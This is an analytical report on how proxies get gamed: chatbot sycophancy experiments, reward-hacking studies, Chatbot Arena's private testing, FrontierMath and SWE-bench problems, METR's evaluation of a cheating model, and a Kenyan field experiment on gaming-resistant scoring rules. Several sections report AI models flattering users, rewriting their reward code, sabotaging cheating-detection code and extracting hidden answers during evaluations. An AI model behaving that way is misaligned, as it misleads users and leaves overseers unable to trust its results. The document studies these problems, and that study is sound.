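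*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, with four sets of instructions. In one test, the model answered neutral exam questions. In another, it answered questions and then faced a simulated user who kept arguing for a wrong answer.

| Instructions | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53% | 82% |
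| None | 54% | 60% |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 54% | 45% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 54% | 9% |

The instructions changed how often the model gave up a correct answer, but they hardly affected how well it answered neutral questions, so they had not made it less knowledgeable. With no special instructions, it also agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, when 50% would have been neutral. When a user said they liked a piece of work, the model's feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that showed a difference. OpenAI's promised tests may have prevented another change as obvious as the one in April 2025, but they evidently did not remove sycophancy from this model.

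### Effects on the people who use them

Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the more realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some got a chatbot that affirmed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and others got one that did not.

People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be because the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The effects were larger when participants only read about an invented conflict.

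Nobody checked who had been at fault in the 800 conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The researchers also measured people's intentions, not their actions. The experiment is still good evidence that one conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour.

In both experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Training a chatbot on those ratings would therefore reward flattery.

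Naveed and Fain found a similar pattern when 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. Participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the version with no special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy. But the two versions designed to flatter did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. Developers may therefore lose some approval by making an already agreeable chatbot more critical, but gain little by making it more agreeable.

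This study found less evidence of harm. Participants changed their opinions about equally often with every version. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbot for feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. The emails were simple, and better feedback might matter more in harder work.

The researchers could not tell whether people disliked disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it. If tone is the problem, developers could teach an accurate chatbot to be kinder. But *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

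### Whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

Sycophancy would be more worrying if learning to please its judges also led a model to cheat in other ways. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, at first by flattering users' political views and later in other ways, such as altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training. It rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials.

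That is about one trial in 700, in tasks designed to make cheating easy. A later experiment found a much stronger effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks the company had used to train its models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with software tools.

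The researchers prevented most of this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. They think the model then no longer associated cheating with bad behaviour in general. If they are right, the damage depends on what a model learns about what its actions mean, as well as on the reward.

These experiments show that reward hacking can spread, but they are weak evidence that ordinary sycophancy does, because the researchers deliberately gave the models opportunities to cheat or instructions for doing so. Nobody has shown that training a chatbot on users' clicks leads it to sabotage code.

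### Better reward models or a different target

One response is to improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that more data and larger reward models helped, and they calculated that regularly collecting fresh comparisons should help too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method for correcting a proxy and a proof that, under its assumptions, optimising the corrected proxy will not leave the system worse than it started. The GPT-4o episode gives this approach some support, since the previous version had a different mix of signals and flattered people less.

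More data seems to bring only slow progress, however. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large model instead of people to judge them. The best true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would require a trillion. For their smallest reward model, growth with the logarithm itself fitted about equally well, in which case doubling the gain would require a million. The amount of optimisation a reward model can safely support also grows only with the logarithm of the data.

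Even a perfect reward model would only predict approval. In both sets of experiments, the gold model's score was the true reward by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the gap between the answers people choose and what they really want. They cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it had grasped a ball. Predicting the raters' choices better would not have helped, because the raters were fooled.

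Sycophancy is largely the same kind of problem as the one with the hospital score, which predicted patients' costs accurately but underestimated how ill some of them were. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the answers that made them less willing to repair their relationships, so a more accurate model of their preferences would have favoured those answers more reliably.

Approval is still useful evidence. A thumbs-down often means the chatbot made a mistake, and people are good at judging whether an answer was clear or followed their instructions. They are worse at judging answers they can't check or answers about their own conduct. For those, developers need another measure, such as fact-checks by experts or follow-up questions about how a decision turned out. Better reward models are worth having, but developers would still need these other measures.

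### Users, developers and everyone else

Users do not all want the same thing, and one person may want comfort after an argument but criticism before submitting a job application. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI, but their own participants gave lower ratings to the version that put accuracy first. These findings may be compatible, because the participants did not know how accurate each version was.

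Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because they gain when people like a chatbot, trust it and come back. But developers also have a reputation to protect, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days even though early users had liked it. Concern for reputation works best against flattery embarrassing enough for people to notice, and does much less to reduce the milder kind that Naveed and Fain measured in a model with no special instructions.

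Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which identifies areas that may need more scrutiny or oversight, followed a New York Times article about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". Some of the harm falls on people other than the user. When someone asks a chatbot about an ordinary quarrel, the partner or friend who does not get an apology is also affected, but only the user rates the answer.

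OpenAI's plan to offer several personalities could help users who disagree about tone, but it would not help the friend, and it could make matters worse if people choose the personality that always takes their side. OpenAI has also said it is exploring ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in the chatbot's default behaviour. That could give the public some influence over the rules, although people outside a conversation would still have no way to know what the chatbot had said about them.

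## AI leaderboards and benchmarks run with the companies they rank

AI developers use people's approval to train their chatbots, and they also compete for it in public. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two answers is better. Its goal is to show which models are most useful to people, and its proxy is a rating based on visitors' votes. The press and the industry follow the ranking closely, so developers have good reason to push their ratings up. A company called Arena (LMArena until 2026) now runs the site and also sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.

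### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models labelled A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't simply choose a famous name.

The site rates chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a chatbot's chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A plain count of wins would favour chatbots that happened to meet weak opponents. Developers use the same formula to turn raters' choices into a reward model's scores.

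Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, on a scale like the one used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Ties aside, a chatbot with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the votes. If chatbot A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly.

This can go wrong if visitors asked different kinds of questions when comparing A with B than when comparing B with C, or if the published results are not a fair sample of all the results.

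### Testing 27 versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its competitors.

"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper about Chatbot Arena, reports that the site let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, then publish a score only for the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers found no private tests by academic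 laboratories.

Publishing only the best score inflates the published rating even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose Meta's 27 versions all have a true rating of 1,300, and each measured rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 27 such errors averages about 20 points, so Meta can expect to publish a score of about 1,320. A competitor that tests one equally good model can expect 1,300.

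| Versions tested | Expected advantage from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

This is selection on noise, and more votes reduce the effect. A rating based on about 1,200 votes against equally strong opponents would have an error of 10 points. With 3,000 votes per version, the error falls to about 6 points, and the best of 50 versions gains about 14 points.

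Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that even this disappears as new votes come in. The objection is sound, and 11 points is close to what the simple calculation gives.

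Better evidence came from the site itself, where the researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is just noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit the noise by publishing only the higher score.

They then submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would not often produce a gap that large, so one version was probably better at winning votes. LMArena considers this a benefit of private testing, since "A good benchmark should help people find the best model". But the version that wins the most votes may win them partly through flattery, or through longer answers that look more thorough, and new votes from similar visitors will not correct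 that.

The Llama 4 case suggests how large this second effect can be. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version that took second place but was not the version people could download. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog (2025), the operator said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when the operator added it, a drop too large to be explained by noise in the ratings.

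### Unequal access to visitors' questions

Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt visitors send to it. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data involving it. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of comparisons its models took part in. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%.

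LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the researchers had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The researchers' own estimates for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides hardly disagree about the numbers. The figure LMArena disputed covered only fully open-source models.

The site also showed some models far more often than others. On its busiest day in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The policy is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the leading developers more data to help them stay ahead.

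To find out how much the data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. Another language model judged whether each answer was better than one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
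|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam results fell slightly. LMArena objected that the experiment shows nothing about scores on the site because ArenaHard uses no human votes. The researchers point out that ArenaHard results have a 98.6% correlation with the site's rankings, but the correlation may be weaker among models trained on the site's own prompts. A multiple-choice exam can't detect improvements in written answers, so the exam results don't prove that the training was useless elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't show how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

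Visitors repeat some prompts, which makes old prompts more valuable. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating can go out of date because visitors' questions change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A retired model that was unusually good at Russian would keep a rating based mainly on English. Arena now says it reweights the votes so that its choice of pairings doesn't bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for how often two models were paired, but it can't make up for missing votes on questions a retired model never answered.

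### What the operator changed

LMArena denied favouring large developers. It said that anyone could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as laboratories such as OpenAI and xAI.

It also denied having an unstated policy, noting that it had published rules for unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to "explicitly state" that all developers could test multiple versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

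Singh and colleagues had asked the operator to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has done neither. Its policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions, get the results privately and withdraw any version they like. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

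Other changes have made the leaderboard more reliable. Arena publishes a list of retired models, a log of changes to its method and the code that calculates the ratings. Developers that put a model on the leaderboard shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. If a developer first tested a model anonymously, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

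New votes remove the advantage from noise only if they carry enough weight in the score. If Arena pools them with an equal number of votes from the private test, about 10 of the 20 points in the example remain. Arena's policy does not specify whether it keeps the private-test votes.

Arena has also become less specific about which models it shows most. The April 2026 edition of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of how Arena might adjust the pairings. The October edition mentions only adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the user experience.

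### Who pays for the leaderboard

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's original paper, acknowledges sponsorship from the venture capital firm a16z and further support from Google, Microsoft and others. After the project became a company, it raised $100 million in May 2025 in a round led by a16z and the University of California's investment office, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. It raised another $150 million in January 2026. In October, Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, led a $200 million round at a $3.1 billion valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

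LMArena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. In January 2026, it named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with (LMArena, 2026). Its annualised revenue had just passed $30 million at that point and reached $100 million by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

None of this is evidence that Arena has changed a ranking to please a customer, and it has a reason not to, since a leaderboard that nobody trusted would be worth little to its investors. But Arena now earns money from companies that want to rank highly, while smaller developers want equal access and the public wants to know which model to use. In October 2026 it also began ranking models on alignment, which includes whether they take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task, so it now judges how trustworthy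 its customers' products are as well as how much people like them. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary results, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

### FrontierMath and its hidden answers

Unlike Arena, most benchmarks use a fixed set of questions with known answers. Publishing these can ruin the test, because a developer may train its model on the answers, perhaps by accident when it collects text from the internet. Keeping them secret protects the benchmark if no developer can see them. But outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps the questions, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines.

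In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The public learned only then that OpenAI had helped pay for the benchmark, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports.

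A confidentiality agreement had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* added that the contractors who wrote the questions had not heard about the funding from Epoch. Its author believed that most people expected Epoch to keep the questions and answers fully private and run the benchmark itself.

Epoch AI then explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. It had access to the questions and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch kept back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

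The 50 withheld questions are the better safeguard, because Epoch can compare a model's score on them with its score on the other 250. But the comparison can reveal only a large advantage, because if a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two sets. A developer that promised not to train on the questions could still use them to choose between versions of its model, much as Meta could use private tests on Arena.

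No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the questions, and o3's result may have been genuine. But OpenAI's competitors had no similar access, so they could not know whether their models were being tested on the same terms as o3. Epoch has since received money from other sources, including a $70,000 grant in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath and $22.7 million in October 2026 for general support. Epoch AI's *Support us* lists both under the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

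### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can also misgrade answers. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix 500 real problems in open-source software, and tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, published an audit of it in February 2026. Its staff examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

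That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every problem properly could therefore lose up to 16 percentage points because of faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. At the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect memorisation of what the faulty tests require. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

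OpenAI looked only at problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the other 362. Tests that accept wrong solutions would mostly be among the problems that models passed. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark and therefore has an interest in the benchmark's reputation. But the problems and tests are public, so others can check OpenAI's findings, which would be much harder with FrontierMath.

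### What to do when a model cheats

Even when the questions are sound, an evaluator has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task, regardless of intent. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, which is an example of reward hacking.

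The evaluators could treat these attempts in three ways, with very different results.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The evaluator's choice can therefore determine whether tasks of this length fall above, at or below the model's time horizon.

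METR normally counts cheating as failure, which may underestimate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with programming skill for finding an answer key. Discarding the attempts could bias the results, because models may cheat most on tasks they can't otherwise solve, and it would have left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

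METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors, but based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

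In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

### Independent evaluators in late 2026

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol also shows how much outside evaluators depend on the companies they assess. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information and did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

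METR learned more because OpenAI gave it the model's unedited reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company. METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. If a future model appears to cheat much less, it may be more honest or just better at hiding its cheating. METR says an evaluator can't tell which from a test before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

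One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for external auditors, but the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

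Evaluators who work inside a company could examine results that it would otherwise keep private, including scores for unreleased versions. They would be most useful if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if they could publish a bad result without its permission.

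## Whether publishing the rule makes it worse: theory and a field experiment in Kenya

Organisations that keep a scoring rule secret usually argue that people would game it if they could read it. Facebook gave this reason for hiding its ranking weights, and benchmark operators hide test questions so that developers can't train on the answers. The argument is plausible, but secrecy has drawbacks, and a decision-maker can also design a rule to withstand gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, compared these options in a field experiment in Kenya that paid people according to rules only some of them could read.

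### How far a reward moves people

Suppose a rule pays β cents for every text message someone sends in a week. Without the reward, the person would send x₀ texts. Each extra text is more of a nuisance than the last, so Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of changing grows with the square of the change. A person who sends x texts then gains

βx − ½c(x − x₀)²

where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. One more text earns β cents and adds about c(x − x₀) to the nuisance. It is worth sending until the two are equal, so

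change in behaviour = β / c

For Kenyan phone users, the researchers estimated c at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent would therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls.

Each extra text also adds β to the person's score, so gaming raises it by β²/c in total. Halving the weight on texts cuts this distortion to a quarter but keeps half of the useful signal, so a rule should give less weight to behaviour that people can change easily.

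Gaming harms predictions because some people game more than others. If everyone gamed equally, the decision-maker could subtract the same amount from every score, and the predictions would not suffer. The 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* confirms this in a simulation, although people still waste effort on gaming.

For example, suppose the right payment for each person is 20 cents plus 1 cent for each text they would naturally send. Half of the people naturally send 10 texts and half send 30. In each group, half never game the rule, and the other half send 28 extra texts for each cent of weight. The table below compares weights of 1 cent and half a cent per text. Each rule includes a constant that keeps the average payment at 40 cents.

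| Person | Right payment | Payment at weight 1 | Payment at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 texts, never games | 30 | 16 | 31.5 |
| 30 texts, never games | 50 | 36 | 41.5 |
| 10 texts, games | 30 | 44 | 38.5 |
| 30 texts, games | 50 | 64 | 48.5 |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 14 cents at full weight and about 6 cents at half weight. Ignoring texts and paying everyone 40 cents would give an error of 10 cents. The full-weight rule would have had no error if nobody gamed it, but here it does worse than ignoring texts.

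Gaming can also improve predictions. If the people the decision-maker wants to reward also find gaming easiest, a raised score is a sign that someone belongs to that group. In simulations of this case, the robust rule did better after people gamed it than the standard rule did before any gaming.

### Why a robust rule is hard to keep

A decision-maker who has adopted the half-weight rule will be tempted to raise the weight. If they treat people's new behaviour as fixed, they will calculate that a weight of 0.67 would cut the error from 6.1 cents to 5.7. But people would game the rule more at the higher weight, and the error would rise to 7.1. The slides for Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* describe a similar problem with "flattening" a rule, which means deliberately giving less weight to data that people can manipulate. Flattening works only if the designer can commit to it.

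Many companies keep their rule secret and regularly retrain it on the latest data, each time assuming that behaviour will stay as it is. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a case where gaming matters a great deal. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and it kept swinging. The robust rule's error was 6.9. Retraining on all past data eventually brought the error down to 7.2, but the company would have made some very bad decisions before then.

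### Paying people in Nairobi to look rich

The experiment imitated "digital credit", small loans that lenders grant based on how applicants use their phones. In 2018 about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Lenders already had trouble with applicants gaming their rules, even though the rules were secret. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day.

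The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi and enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and use of other apps. It did not record what people said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. Participants received 100 shillings (about $1) a week for uploading their data, plus anything they earned from a weekly challenge.

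For the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how participants normally used their phones and how easily they changed that behaviour. Some participants got a flat bonus regardless of what they did. The app offered others a reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and chose the behaviour and the amount at random. A few faced a penalty instead.

People changed their texting more easily than their calling, and what they sent more easily than what they received. Simple counts were also easier to change than complicated patterns, such as how much someone's texting varied from day to day. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rule could change their behaviour twice as easily as someone at the 10th. Those who said they were good with technology were about 9% better at gaming the rule, so most of the difference came from things the researchers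 had not measured.

The main test ran from November 2019 to January 2020. In one challenge, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Other challenges rewarded them for appearing intelligent, married or skilled with technology. The payment rose smoothly with the score, and the researchers compared it with the payment each person's real characteristics warranted.

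They built two rules for each characteristic, each using at most three behaviours. The standard rule came from LASSO, a common statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors. It assumed that people would go on using their phones as usual. The robust rule allowed for the gaming that its own weights would cause. For income, the weights in cents were:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Standard rule | Robust rule |
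|---|---|---|---|
| Call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

Both rules reward calls, which are fairly hard to change, but the robust rule's penalty on sent texts is almost three quarters smaller than the standard rule's. By the formula β/c, the standard penalty would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week, and the robust penalty about three fewer.

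The app assigned people at random to a secret or a published version of the rule. Everyone saw what the app was meant to predict and how much they could earn. People with the published version also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour.

### What publishing cost

Participants who could not see the rule often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could read it. Many of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

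The following table gives the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics. Most payments were around $3 or $4.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, while publishing the robust rule raised its error by 11%. This left the published robust rule with an error 9% higher than that of the secret standard rule. The published robust rule was clearly better than the published standard one (p = 0.021), although the difference for income alone could easily be due to chance.

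These estimates have changed between versions of the study. An early version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimated that publishing reduced accuracy by 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust one. A 2023 draft, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, gave 17% and 6%. In every version, the robust rule lost less than half as much accuracy as the standard one.

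A check in the appendix makes it less certain that publishing a rule increases its error. Björkegren and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had practised in earlier weeks, when the app paid them for a behaviour that later appeared in a rule. The standard rule's error was then higher when it was secret ($5.12) than when it was published ($4.68), and so was the robust rule's ($4.41 and $4.11). The figures for the secret rules are imprecise, so this doesn't show that publishing helped. The researchers call the results similar to the main ones, which is true of the robust rule's advantage but not of the effect of publishing. The experiment is therefore better evidence for robust rules than for secrecy.

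The researchers also chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed for them. This favoured cases unusually sensitive to gaming, so the 23% probably overstates the effect for a typical prediction. Their model had predicted an even larger effect, with an error of $7.78 for the published standard rule, but the actual error was $4.64.

A real lender could lose more than this, because a loan can be worth much more than $10 and borrowers have months to learn. Phone data also explained only about 3% of the differences in participants' income, so there was little accuracy for gaming to reduce. The experiment's technical problems included a server failure that lost a week of data. The researchers also made a mistake in calculating the robust rule, which they fixed only in the last week. They estimate that the median robust rule they used still achieved 90% of the improvement the corrected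 method would have given.

A decision-maker may not need such an elaborate method. The researchers simulated a simpler one that dropped the half of the behaviours that were easiest to change and applied LASSO to the rest. For income, its error once the rule was published was $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for ordinary LASSO. For intelligence, it did not improve predictions, because the behaviours it dropped also carried useful information. Measuring how easily people can change each behaviour is probably the most valuable step, whichever method a decision-maker uses. Asking people to guess is a weak substitute. When 171 people, mostly online workers, predicted how much Kenyans would change each behaviour, the difficulty implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty.

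### When secrecy confuses the decision-maker

Strategic classification is the study of rules that sort people into groups when those people can change their data to get into a better group. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that has designed a robust rule but still keeps it secret, so applicants try to learn it from what happened to their friends. In Germany, volunteers have collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

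Suppose people who would repay a loan have a credit score of at least 650 without trying to raise it, and anyone can raise their score by up to 50 points. The bank therefore sets its cutoff at 700. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone between 650 and 699 raises their score to 700 and gets a loan. Nobody below 650 can reach 700, so the bank makes no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff secret, and applicants think it is 695. Someone with a score of 660 raises it to 695 and is refused. Someone with 697 thinks they have already passed, does nothing, and is also refused. The applicants were wrong by only five points, but the bank has turned away everyone who started between 650 and 699, all of whom would have repaid. If applicants had guessed 705, the bank would have lost only those who started between 650 and 654, who would have thought the cutoff was out of reach.

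Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as

price of opacity = error rate with a secret rule − error rate with the same rule published

A positive price means that publishing the rule makes decisions more accurate. The price can provably be positive even when applicants have learned the rule almost perfectly, because a robust rule encourages many people to move just past the cutoff, where small mistakes matter most. A bank that hides its rule also no longer knows what target people are aiming for. Experiments with loan data suggest that secrecy does the most harm to people with few social connections, who have fewer results to learn from.

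Secrecy can also reduce errors, because applicants' mistakes sometimes happen to correct the bank's. It did so in the main results from Kenya, where the robust rule's typical error was $0.42 lower when it was secret. The payments there had no cutoff, so someone who fell slightly short lost only a little money. Participants also had little time to work out a secret rule. Ghalme and colleagues' result therefore applies best to yes-or-no decisions that an organisation makes for years, such as approving loans. A bank that knew what applicants believed could design its rule around their mistakes, but finding that out is probably harder than telling them the cutoff.

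### Improvement and deliberate vagueness

People may respond to a rule by improving their behaviour, not only by making themselves look better. For example, a borrower who learns that a lender rewards paying bills on time may start paying them on time. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, finds that publishing a rule can make its predictions more accurate, even if people can easily game some of the data. Publishing the rule can give people a reason to improve the things that matter to the company, though those people don't always benefit.

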